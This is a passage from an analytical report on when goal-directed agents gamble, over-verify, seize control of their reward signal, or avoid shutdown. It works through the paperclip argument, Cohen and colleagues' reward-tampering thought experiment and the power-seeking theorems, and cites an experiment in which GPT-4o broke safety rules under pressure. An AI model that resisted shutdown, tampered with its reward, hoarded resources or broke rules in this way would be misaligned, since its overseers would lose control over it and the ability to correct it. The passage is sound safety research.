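| 14 to 22 | Risky coin twice, safe coin once | 25% |
| 23 to 31 | Risky coin three times | 12.5% |

An agent that wants 4 units is certain to get them and survive. An agent that wants 5 must gamble, because the safe coin can't take it past 4. It succeeds half the time and goes broke the other half. It doesn't matter when this agent gambles, so both agents could flip the safe coin in the first two rounds, and an observer would see no difference between them until the last round.

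With this safe coin, the highest aspiration level an agent can reach without risk is its starting budget plus the number of rounds. In a ten-round game, an agent that wanted 5, or anything up to 11, could get it safely. An agent that wants no more than this safe maximum should be cautious even when the horizon is so short that an insatiable agent would gamble.

How the agent values falling short is just as important. Suppose all units up to its aspiration level are equally valuable and any beyond it are worthless. An agent with an aspiration level of 5 then gets 4 units for certain from the safe coin, while a gamble would be worth half of 5, or 2.5. It should play safe even though it will never be fully satisfied. It has a reason to gamble only if its aspiration level is above 8. As with the roulette player who needs a fixed sum, the recklessness comes from treating any smaller amount as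 worthless.

An all-or-nothing aspiration can also make a rich agent gamble. Suppose the assistant has a satisfaction of 200 and one round left, and wants to finish with at least 205. Asking a question would leave it at 201, which is too low. A moderate answer succeeds 90% of the time and an extreme answer 95%, so it chooses the extreme answer despite the possible loss of 100. An insatiable assistant with the same satisfaction would choose the moderate answer, because at that level it bears its losses in full. Limited liability protects an agent only from losses beyond its budget, but an agent with an all-or-nothing goal is indifferent between all outcomes below its aspiration level, even when it is far from ruin.

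Once the agent has what it wants, it needs a larger reserve only if it has to take risks. For example, an agent that wants 4 units but must flip the risky coin once would want 14 units and no more, so that it would still have 4 after a loss.

An ambitious aspiration makes the agent in the coin game reckless only because its time is limited. Without a deadline, the safe coin would eventually take it to any target. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (2026) proves a related result for games in which a player chooses between gambles and tries never to go broke. A strategy gives the best chance of surviving forever if and only if it also gives the best chance of reaching every higher fortune before ruin. In those games, an agent that wants a little more than it has should therefore play the same way as one that wants much more.

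Some experiments with language models suggest that goals can have this effect. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, prompts that encouraged models to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate when the models could choose their bet sizes. But the models also played for longer, which could explain the bankruptcies even if they weren't deliberately gambling to reach a target.

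*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) tested models whose task conflicted with a safety rule, such as an urgent trip with a ban on flying. As pressure rose, the share of safety constraints that GPT-4o satisfied fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Breaking a rule and risking ruin can both become attractive when permitted methods can't reach the goal, though they aren't the same thing. The researchers designed the tasks to create a conflict between goal and rule, so the results don't show how often it arises in ordinary use.

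### When somebody else pays for the loss

An agent often acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gives it its task. If the agent stops when its budget runs out but the principal has to pay any remaining debt, the two have different reasons to take risks.

In the three-round coin game, the agent's best plan gives it an average final budget of 6.875, but it also leaves a debt of 9 in 62.5% of games, or 5.625 on average. A principal who pays that debt ends up with 1.25 on average, compared with 4 if the agent had flipped the safe coin every time. This can happen even if the agent understands its task and has no wish to harm the principal.

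A principal could threaten a human agent with a lawsuit or the loss of their reputation. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that liability can't deter AI agents, because they have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

Penalising the bad outcome more heavily may not stop the agent from gambling, because its budget also limits the penalty. Suppose the risky coin's loss rises from 10 units to a million. An agent with 1 unit still loses only 1. After winning once, it would no longer gamble again, because a loss would now take all 11 of its units. But its best plans still include one gamble and leave it with 6.5 units on average, compared with 4 from playing safe.

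A penalty works if the agent's objective counts it separately from the budget. In the same game, a separate penalty of more than 5 for going broke makes the safe coin the best choice in every round. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) tests algorithms with an adjustable penalty of this kind, which lets a designer trade the survival rate against the average final budget. But if the penalty covers every permanent stop, it also gives the agent a reason to resist a shutdown that the principal wants.

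Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding the alternatives instead. They prove that a large enough bonus can always steer the agent away from a bad outcome if some other option shares no outcomes with the one that risks it. When the agent has one round and 1 unit left, the risky coin is worth 4.5 to it and the safe coin 1, so a bonus of more than 3.5 for the safe outcome is enough. Limited liability doesn't weaken the bonus, because it only limits losses.

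The method is less useful when good and bad options share outcomes. If the assistant can't ask questions, it has to choose between moderate and extreme answers, and either can leave the person satisfied, so a bonus for satisfaction would mostly reward both. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that in this case the principal can't rule out the worst outcome when satisfaction is low. Their example allows an exception, because only the moderate answer can produce ordinary dissatisfaction. With one round left and a satisfaction of 10, a bonus of more than 20 for that outcome would make the assistant prefer the moderate answer, although few principals would want to reward an assistant for dissatisfying people.

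The principal can also have a longer horizon than the agent. An assistant that plans for 50 rounds may gamble when its owner, who hopes for 500, would prefer it to be careful. Lengthening the agent's horizon can help, but it takes more computation. According to the paper, the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the game divided by the safer option's advantage in survival, so a small advantage can require a much longer horizon. A longer horizon doesn't solve the liability problem, because the agent may still gamble as the end approaches.

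Five of the paper's authors later co-wrote *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues), which recommends limiting the abilities and resources of AI agents and combining them into larger systems. Tight limits can reduce the harm an agent can do. But if running out of resources ends the agent's task and somebody else bears its losses, a small budget near a deadline makes gambling attractive. A principal can avoid much of this danger by setting a goal the agent can reach safely within its budget and giving it some credit for partial success.

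## The machine asked for exactly one million paperclips

An agent that has reached its goal may still have something to gain, because it can never be certain that it succeeded. Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose somebody asks a superintelligent machine for at least one million paperclips. If the machine updates its beliefs by Bayes's theorem, it never puts the chance that it has failed at exactly zero, because its evidence could always be misleading. Making more paperclips lowers that chance slightly, and the machine loses nothing by making them, so it has a reason to continue after the first million.

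An order for exactly one million paperclips would stop the machine from making extra ones, but it could still keep recounting them and inspecting each one for defects. Bostrom imagined it building more and more computing hardware to look for mistakes it had overlooked, such as a false memory of having made the paperclips at all. An order for anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 would still leave the machine unsure whether it had succeeded, and so would a smaller order. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, retells the argument with ten paperclips.

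*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it doesn't stop when the cauldron is full. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated the broom as a program rewarded for a full cauldron but not for extra water. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will keep fetching water if it has resources to spare, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Mickey wanted the broom to have a "task-like" goal, one that a system can complete without trying too hard, but the goal was open-ended because the broom was maximising its probability of success.

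### Three kinds of doubt

The machine may be uncertain whether it has met its goal, whether the goal will stay met, and whether it will still be running if something needs repair. These uncertainties call for different precautions. If it may have made too few paperclips, it should count them again. If the paperclips could later rust or be stolen, it should store them in a vault. It has a reason to protect itself only if it may have to fix something later.

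Suppose the cauldron has to be full this evening and has a 5% chance of leaking before then. A running broom will fix 99% of leaks in time, so the chance of failure is 0.05% if the broom keeps running and 5% if somebody stops it. Staying on is therefore worth 4.95% of the value of the goal.

If the broom lines the cauldron, the chance of a leak falls to 0.1%, and staying on is then worth only about 0.1% of the goal. Making the result more durable can therefore replace self-preservation. The lining is also worth a hundred times as much to a broom that expects somebody to switch it off as to one that expects to keep running, because a broom that is off can't fix leaks and nobody else will.

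The wording of the goal determines which doubts apply. A machine that has to make a million paperclips at some point can ignore what happens to them afterwards. If it has to keep a million paperclips in existence forever, it can never finish. Bostrom's machine mainly doubts whether it has met its goal. In the earlier examples of the fortified button and the red car, the goal has to stay met.

### When checking stops

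Suppose the machine puts the chance of a mistake at 1%. Each check finds and corrects nine in ten of the mistakes that might remain, so it cuts that chance tenfold. Each check also uses up one millionth of the goal's value.

| Check | Chance of a mistake afterwards | Gain, in millionths of the goal's value | Cost, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 900 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 90 | 1 |
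| 4 | 0.0001% | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.00001% | 0.9 | 1 |

The machine stops after four checks, because a fifth would lose more than it gained. It would make seven if the loss from each check were a thousand times smaller, and would never stop if there were no loss. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the loss being exactly zero, or so small that the machine has used an enormous amount of resources before it stops.

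The relevant drawbacks are those for the machine itself. If it has no other use for a planet's worth of metal, it loses nothing by using it, however badly people need the metal. Gallow objects to the common assumption that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this is an assumption about the machine's desires, which we are supposed not to know. Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have and still not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail.

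This is a good reply to predictions about machines with unknown desires, but Bostrom specifies what his machine desires. It wants only its paperclips, so the only downsides it can recognise are risks to them.

Such risks could be enough to stop the machine from checking again. Suppose checks have no other downside, but each one has a 1 in 10 million chance of ruining the paperclips beyond repair. The machine then stops after five checks, because a sixth would be more likely to do harm than to correct a mistake.

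Some doubts also remain however many times the machine checks. If its camera is faulty, every recount may repeat the same error. Bostrom's answer was that the machine could always build more hardware to search for new ways to reduce the risk. That may be true of a superintelligence that no rival can stop, but it is an extra assumption. A machine that can't rule out failure has a reason to act only if acting is more likely to help than to harm.

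### Rival aims

People rarely count anything a thousand times, because they have other things to do. A machine with several goals would also have to take time and resources from one goal to check whether it had met another.

Other goals restrain the machine only while they still need the resources it would use for recounting. Suppose it has to make a million staples as well as a million paperclips. While it is making staples, recounting the paperclips delays the staples. Once it has made both, it is still unsure of both counts and has no other use for its resources. A second goal without an upper limit would always compete for resources, so the machine would soon stop counting paperclips, but it would then want unlimited resources for the second goal.

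An aim that conflicts with using resources works better, such as preserving wildlife or avoiding a penalty that designers build in. Suppose the first check takes 1 tonne of hardware and each later check takes ten times as much as the last. If the machine loses a billionth of the goal's value for every tonne it uses, it makes four checks and uses 1,111 tonnes. If the penalty is a thousand times smaller, it makes five checks and uses 11,111 tonnes. Without a penalty, its use of resources has no limit. Designers can therefore get the size of the penalty badly wrong and still keep the machine's use of resources within bounds.

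Deciding what the penalty should cover is harder. If it counts only hardware that the machine owns, the machine can avoid it by renting. Bostrom considered goals that limit a system's impact on the world and warned that a bad measure of impact would lead to bad trade-offs. Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 12* suggested fixed limits on computation, energy and space, along with permission to stop at something like 89% to 95% certainty. One of them added that Bostrom thought a machine would still be extremely difficult to constrain this way.

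### Milk, now or by a deadline

Gallow describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would be irrational for this machine because it would delay the milk.

The example shows that urgency can rule out long preparations, but it doesn't cover what the machine does after the delivery. The machine might have brought cream by mistake, and since late milk is presumably better than none, it would have a reason to check. If checking had no downside, it would have a reason to keep checking forever.

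One reply to Bostrom calls this the over-verification problem and argues that a safe goal needs limits on both time and quantity. Suppose the machine has to deliver the milk within ten minutes. After that, nothing it does can change whether it succeeded. Checking was useful only because the machine could correct any mistakes it found, so it now has no reason to check, even if it is still unsure.

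Bostrom's argument extends to the deadline, since the machine can't be certain that its clock is right. If it assigns a 1 in a billion chance to there still being time, and a 1% chance to having brought the wrong thing, a late check is worth at most one part in 100 billion of the goal. Almost any penalty for checking would outweigh that, so a deadline makes it much easier to stop the machine with a small penalty. With no penalty, though, the machine would still check.

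A deadline also leaves the machine free to do anything before it, such as sending 50 couriers in case 49 of them crash. A ten-minute deadline leaves little time to build anything, but one a century away would rule out very little. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and easily met goals make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable.

### A new order every year

The same reply to Bostrom holds that repeated goals, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, are also safe. Converting the Earth into checking equipment could cause a geological disaster, provoke human opposition or even anger a god. Each of these events is unlikely, but after thousands of recounts, a mistake in this year's total is even less likely. Any of these events could prevent next year's production, so the machine should leave the Earth alone.

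This is a convincing argument against endless recounting. But a machine with a repeated goal could also lose future years of production, so it has a strong reason to protect itself and its factory. If something could end production permanently, the machine should weigh the risk of drastic action against that danger, which may be much larger than the chance of a miscount.

Suppose each successful year is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per year. The machine can take a drastic step that would cut its yearly risk of permanent failure tenfold but might destroy it at once. The table shows the largest risk of immediate destruction the machine would accept, calculated with the formula for permanent failure from the start of the report. The last column gives the same figure for a machine that cares about only one year's order.

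| Yearly risk now | Yearly risk afterwards | Largest risk accepted, repeated goal | Largest risk accepted, one-year goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 45% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 0.009% | 0.00009% |

At a yearly risk of 1%, the machine with the repeated goal would accept almost an even chance of immediate destruction, because it would probably fail within the next century anyway. If it is already very safe, it should refuse nearly every gamble. A repeated goal therefore discourages drastic action only when the machine faces little risk if it carries on as it is.

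The one-year machine is much less willing to take such risks. An owner who wants paperclips every year could give it a new order each January, but this works only if the machine cares only about its current order. Once it starts to care about future orders, it has the same reasons to protect itself as the machine with the repeated goal.

### Satisficers and extreme plans

So far the machine has had a goal that can be fully satisfied, but it has still looked for the plan most likely to achieve it. A satisficer might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. A factory with a 99% chance would meet that threshold, and raising the chance further would add nothing.

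Bostrom replied that a satisficer might not choose the modest plan. If the first plan it thinks of is to maximise the probability of success by every available means, that plan also passes the test, and the satisficer has no reason to look for another.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains that a plan with higher expected utility than another meets every minimum standard the other meets. A satisficer that can meet its standard at all can therefore always do so by maximising. A maximiser can't rely on satisficing in the same way, because many plans that are good enough are not the best.

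This shows that a satisficer may maximise, but not that it has a reason to. Suppose it needs an 80% chance of success and has a plan that offers 90%. Doubts about its sensors might lower that to 89%, but the plan would still be good enough, so the satisficer wouldn't need to do more.

A very high standard gives a satisficer a reason to take precautions that a lower standard would only permit. If the machine in the checking example demanded a 99.9999% chance of success, every acceptable plan would need at least four checks. A satisficer could also end up maximising through delegation, because planning takes effort and "build a maximiser and give it the job" could be an easy plan to find. Soares similarly warns that a system with a task-like goal may contain subprocesses that pursue open-ended goals, such as optimising its use of memory.

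In other cases, the result depends on how the satisficer searches. Herbert Simon's hungry organism took the first heap of food it saw, which was harmless because it could find only heaps of food. A superintelligence could find far stranger options. A rule to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources would give it a motive to stop, but the rule, like a penalty, depends on measuring resources properly.

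Armstrong also considered an agent that wants its expected utility to stay within a range, so that an extreme plan would score above it. Suppose three actions produce 0, 5 and 10 units of utility, and the agent wants an average between 4 and 6. Somebody will remove one action at random, and the agent has to decide in advance which action it would choose from each pair that could remain. It can reach an average of 5 by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These choices don't rank the actions consistently, so no maximiser would make them.

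In the discussion below his post, a reader asked what would stop such an agent from gathering endless resources to make staying in the range 99.999% likely instead of 99.9%. Armstrong replied that the design neither prevented nor required this. The agent could still use an extreme plan if it added deliberate inefficiency to bring the average down. It might also avoid learning whether it had succeeded, since the answer could push its estimate out of the range. Armstrong conceded that the design was not really any better than a satisficer.

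### Protecting a bounded reward

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a program learns which actions lead to a numerical reward. Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing what the designers meant to reward. Bostrom argued that a machine that could set its own reward to the maximum would still have reason to act, because, like an addict securing a supply, it would have to make sure the reward continued.

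*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) developed this into a more formal argument, which Cohen explained in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The argument uses a thought experiment in which a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world.

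Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera records. To find out which, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper. The agent then knows that it can get the maximum reward by controlling what the camera records, and it has a reason to prevent interference.

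The reward can never exceed 1 at any moment, but the agent can make it more secure. Cohen described an agent that raises its chance of receiving the maximum for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, perhaps by building a defence against comets. An agent that doesn't discount the future should value this improvement as much as about 11 months of maximum reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the improvement is worth only about 47 minutes of maximum reward. But even that small gain is a reason to build the defence if the agent keeps receiving its full reward while building, because it gives up nothing.

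The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the conclusion as competition for natural resources. A sufficiently advanced agent would take the energy that people need to grow food.

Cohen and colleagues base this conclusion on six assumptions:

- The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
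- It doesn't consider the designers' intended explanation far more plausible than the alternative.
- Experiments to tell the explanations apart cost it little.
- It is possible for the agent to gain enough control to secure its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, in this case people, if winning is possible.

The third assumption can fail even for a very capable system. Cohen said that, for a chess program, the hypothesis that it gets rewards for winning is much simpler than one involving a computer on Earth that it could tamper with. The argument applies better to agents that have to understand cameras, computers and people to do their work.

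One objection from Cohen's interviewers was that a small, sealed room might protect the camera with far fewer resources than taking over the world. Cohen replied by pointing to the threat of a comet. He also said that people feel using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build that feeling into an agent. This is the weakest part of the argument that the agent would keep using resources, because a modest penalty on resource use would be enough to make it stop. Designing a penalty that covers every resource is difficult, but the agent wouldn't need to share people's feelings about energy.

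The interviewers also asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own code. Cohen replied that an agent concerned with the camera's number gains nothing by changing its code. It would also become wary of anything new once it was nearly certain of its reward, because trying it might go wrong. That caution should also apply to some defensive projects. An agent with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of losing its reward shouldn't build a comet shield if building it is more dangerous than the comets.

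Other critics question whether trained agents pursue reward at all. Training might instead produce an agent that values the things it did to earn reward, such as solving problems or finishing games. Cohen and colleagues' argument would then apply only if valuing those things gave the agent a similar reason to tamper.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including making agents short-sighted or risk-averse, and raise concerns about each. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, examines an agent that judges each action by the worst result that any plausible model of the world predicts. One model might predict a high reward for taking control of the camera. If another predicts that the operators will be dissatisfied and give a low reward, the agent uses the low figure and never tries it. Pessimism can thus keep an agent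 from discovering that it could take over its reward. This works only if the agent's models include one in which tampering goes badly.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on bounded rewards. Its agents were trained to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They earned a reward for finishing and up to 0.75 more for relieving artificial needs that worked somewhat like hunger. When the agents had an action that reset those needs at once, only 2 of 80 learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

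The best policy would have used the reset once or twice and still finished the task, because finishing brought a higher total reward. The agents failed to learn this policy, and their choices stayed close to random. When each use of the reset carried a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 agents solved the task, and when the penalty was 0.1, all of them did. In a simplified version of the task with the same rate of growth in the needs, a penalty of about 0.011 was enough to make the best policy stop using the reset. A penalty that is large enough in theory may therefore have to be larger for agents that learn by trial and error.

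Limiting a reward doesn't by itself keep an agent on task, but Metoyer's agents did not hoard resources or build defences either. They had no reason to, because nothing in the grid world could take the reset away. A test of Cohen's argument would have to include a threat to the reward and let the agents use resources to guard against it.

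## Shutdown in the power-seeking theorems

The machines in the last few examples had known goals, but AI researchers have also tried to predict how an agent with unknown goals would treat its own shutdown. Their results, known as the power-seeking theorems, are based on counting possible goals. Far fewer goals are best served by shutdown than by something else.

### Counting goals

Most of these theorems build on a model that Turner, Smith and colleagues introduced in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). It is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and collects a reward from each state it visits. Shutdown is an absorbing state, meaning that every action the agent takes in it leaves the agent there.

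In this model, shutdown has its own reward, which the agent keeps receiving after it has stopped. Shutdown can therefore be the best state, as it would be for an agent rewarded only for being off. It is an absorbing state, meaning the agent can never leave it, but it is not always ruinous.

Suppose an agent can shut down or go to any of nine other end states, and it stays forever wherever it goes. We draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A maximiser goes to the state with the highest reward, which is equally likely to be any of the ten, so it picks shutdown 10% of the time.

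The uniform distribution isn't essential. Of all the ways to assign any ten different rewards to the ten states, one in ten gives shutdown the highest reward. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take a reward function, which gives the reward of every state, and count how many of its rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown and how many make it optimal to shut down. Whichever rewards we start with, the first count is at least as large as the second, and it is larger if the agent has at least two other states to settle in. But every rearrangement counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with those rewards. "Most" is therefore a count of goals, and we need a further assumption to turn it into a probability.

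The maximiser is just as unlikely to pick any other particular end state as it is to pick shutdown, and Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend not to settle in any one given state. A robot that wouldn't settle in the middle of a room may still pass through there on the way to somewhere else. It can't pass through shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

The agent also has to care about the long run, because the better end states may take time to reach. Suppose the nine other end states lie beyond a corridor that takes one period to cross and has a random reward of its own. If *d* is the discount factor, shutting down is worth *r*/(1 − *d*), where *r* is the reward of shutdown. Crossing the corridor is worth *c* + *dm*/(1 − *d*), where *c* is the reward of the corridor and *m* is the highest of the nine rewards beyond it. Multiplying both by 1 − *d* shows that the agent shuts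 down if *r* is greater than

(1 − *d*)*c* + *dm*.

On average *c* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.9, so the chance of shutdown is 0.5 − 0.4*d*.

| Discount factor | Chance that the agent shuts down |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 10% |

With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the next state, and shutdown and the corridor are equally likely to be better. With a factor of 1, it considers only its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues prove their broadest result about shutdown for this limiting case. Their results for lower discount factors require the paths available after one action to include an exact copy, with the states relabelled, of the paths available after the other. They acknowledge that few environments are so symmetrical.

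### What a satisficer does

The count can apply even to an agent that doesn't maximise anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four. Each order that favours death can be turned into two that favour fruit, one by swapping death's utility with the cherry's and the other by swapping it with the apple's.

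Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if swaps like these change what the agent chooses. They prove that if each setting that leads to death has *n* distinct counterparts that lead to survival, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. An agent that goes to the ghost regardless of its utilities isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

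Every procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable in this way, including a satisficer that picks at random among all the states that meet its threshold. With ten end states and a threshold of 0.5, this satisficer picks shutdown 10% of the time, as often as the maximiser does (ignoring the 1 draw in 1,024 in which no state meets the threshold). Lowering the threshold to 0.1 makes shutdown acceptable more often, but it does the same for the other nine states, so the figure remains 10%.

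Now suppose the satisficer considers shutdown first and looks at other states only if shutdown falls below its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts shutdown half the time, however many other states exist.

| Agent | Picks shutdown with 9 other end states | Picks shutdown with 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 10% | 1% |
| Satisficer, random acceptable state | 10% | 1% |
| Satisficer, shutdown considered first | 50% | 50% |
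| Satisficer, shutdown considered last | 0.1% | less than 1 in 10³⁰ |

All three satisficers have the same aspiration level, so whether a satisficer avoids shutdown also depends on how it searches. The aspiration level doesn't affect how often the satisficer that picks at random shuts down. For the one that considers shutdown first, lowering the level from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the chance of accepting shutdown from 50% to 90%. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't cover this satisficer, because its choice depends on the order of the states as well as their utilities. If all ten rewards are above the aspiration level, it shuts down however they are rearranged.

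Satiable maximisers are in a similar position. If rewards above 0.5 add no value for an agent, it will usually have several equally good states to choose from, and its choice depends on how it breaks the tie. With a rule that favours shutdown, it shuts down half the time and loses no value. The same rule would have almost no effect on an insatiable maximiser, which rarely faces an exact tie.

The result also depends on whether we count actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of another video game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. An agent that picks an action at random then dies four times in five. An agent that picks an outcome at random, and knows how to reach it, almost always climbs down, because nearly all outcomes lie beyond the ladder. They compare this to the difference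 between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

The theorem therefore matters most for agents that are good at reaching the outcomes they prefer. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its rewards could not have sent it to the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. They call this speculation, but it is plausible, since people want training methods that work for many tasks.

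### Goals that fit the training

Developers reward the behaviour they want, which should rule out many of the goals an agent could learn. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that enough goals remain for the theorem to apply. They consider every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random.

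They illustrate the idea with CoinRun, a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was equally consistent with a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down. The rewards of states it never visited had no effect on its training, so rearranging those rewards produces other goals that also fit its training. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Here *n* is the number of states that the agent can reach and keep returning to, provided that its discounted visits to each one add up to more than 1. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals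 that fit lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

A higher discount factor *d* makes more states count. If the agent arrives in a state after *k* steps and then stays there, its discounted visits add up to *d*ᵏ⁻¹/(1 − *d*). This total is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away when *d* is 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when *d* is 0.99.

The visits have to add up to more than 1 because shutdown gives its reward only once in this model. This one-time reward can matter more than the number of states. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has to choose between shutdown and a single other state where it can stay forever, and both rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, the agent would choose it half the time. Because shutdown gives its reward only once, while staying in the other state is worth ten times that state's reward, the agent chooses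 shutdown only 5% of the time. With nine such states to choose from instead of one, making shutdown's reward one-time lowers the chance of shutdown from 10% to 1 in 10 billion.

These low figures depend on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that rewards are never negative. If both rewards were drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the agent with one alternative would again choose shutdown half the time, because staying on could leave it stuck in a bad state forever.

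### Keeping options and keeping reserves

Krakovna and Kramar's agent has two reasons to avoid shutdown. Shutdown rules out other states, one of which the agent may prefer, and it ends a stream of rewards. The loss of future rewards is also why permanent failure was so serious for the patient agent at the start of the report. That agent assigned no value to being stopped, so it would reject shutdown even if it had only one other option. It would also reject shutdown if it were a satisficer that considered shutdown first, because a state worth zero can't meet a standard above zero.

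Neither reason explains why an agent would build up reserves. In these theorems, the agent shuts down only if it chooses to, so there is no risk for a reserve to reduce. The theorems therefore don't show how large a safety margin an agent wants, or when it would stop accumulating. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. A theorem about precaution would need to include a threat, such as an operator who might press the off switch in any period, and a resource that made shutdown less likely.

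Reserves and options are also useful to different agents. An agent that knows exactly what it wants has little use for extra options, but it may still want a reserve if something could go wrong on the way. Turner and colleagues measure the power a state gives by the best reward an agent could get from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. In one of their examples, one route gives access to three end states, and a shortcut leads to only two of them. The longer route gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the shortcut is better for two thirds of randomly drawn goals because it leads to the state the agent wants. Gallow's superintelligence that has to fetch milk quickly skips its preparations for a similar reason.

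Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports a related distinction from Gallow, who found that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. Gallow argues that keeping options open is different from maximizing the chance that they stay open. For example, an agent could decline to shut itself down and still do nothing to guard its off switch. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

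### How far an agent would go

Thorstad's main objection is that arguments about power-seeking often treat three different claims as one:

- **Goal realisation:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

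More money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Like Gallow's example of becoming a billionaire, this illustrates that an agent might not pursue something useful, let alone pursue it whatever it has to sacrifice.

The same distinction applies to safety margins. The patient agent stopped reducing its risk of failure when a further reduction would still have helped it achieve its goal, but wasn't worth what it would have had to give up. The theorems leave out what an agent gives up for safety, so we can't use them to predict where it would stop.

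A defender can reply that Thorstad's restraint comes from caring about other things, and that a machine that wants only paperclips has no such scruples. This is true of that machine, but it makes the argument depend on how badly an agent's values differ from ours. Thorstad points out that an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. Thorstad also suggests that capable systems understand human values better than the simple agents in many examples do. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, because a system can give the right answer without acting on it.

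Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seeking power over people. In the usual argument, shutdown avoidance explains why we couldn't switch off an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why the agent would try. This is a good objection to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophe, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about self-preservation.

Thorstad challenges the reliance on counting states with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 81 states and there are nine end states outside it, a maximiser with random rewards should enter Dreamland 90% of the time. Either we can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or the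 number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

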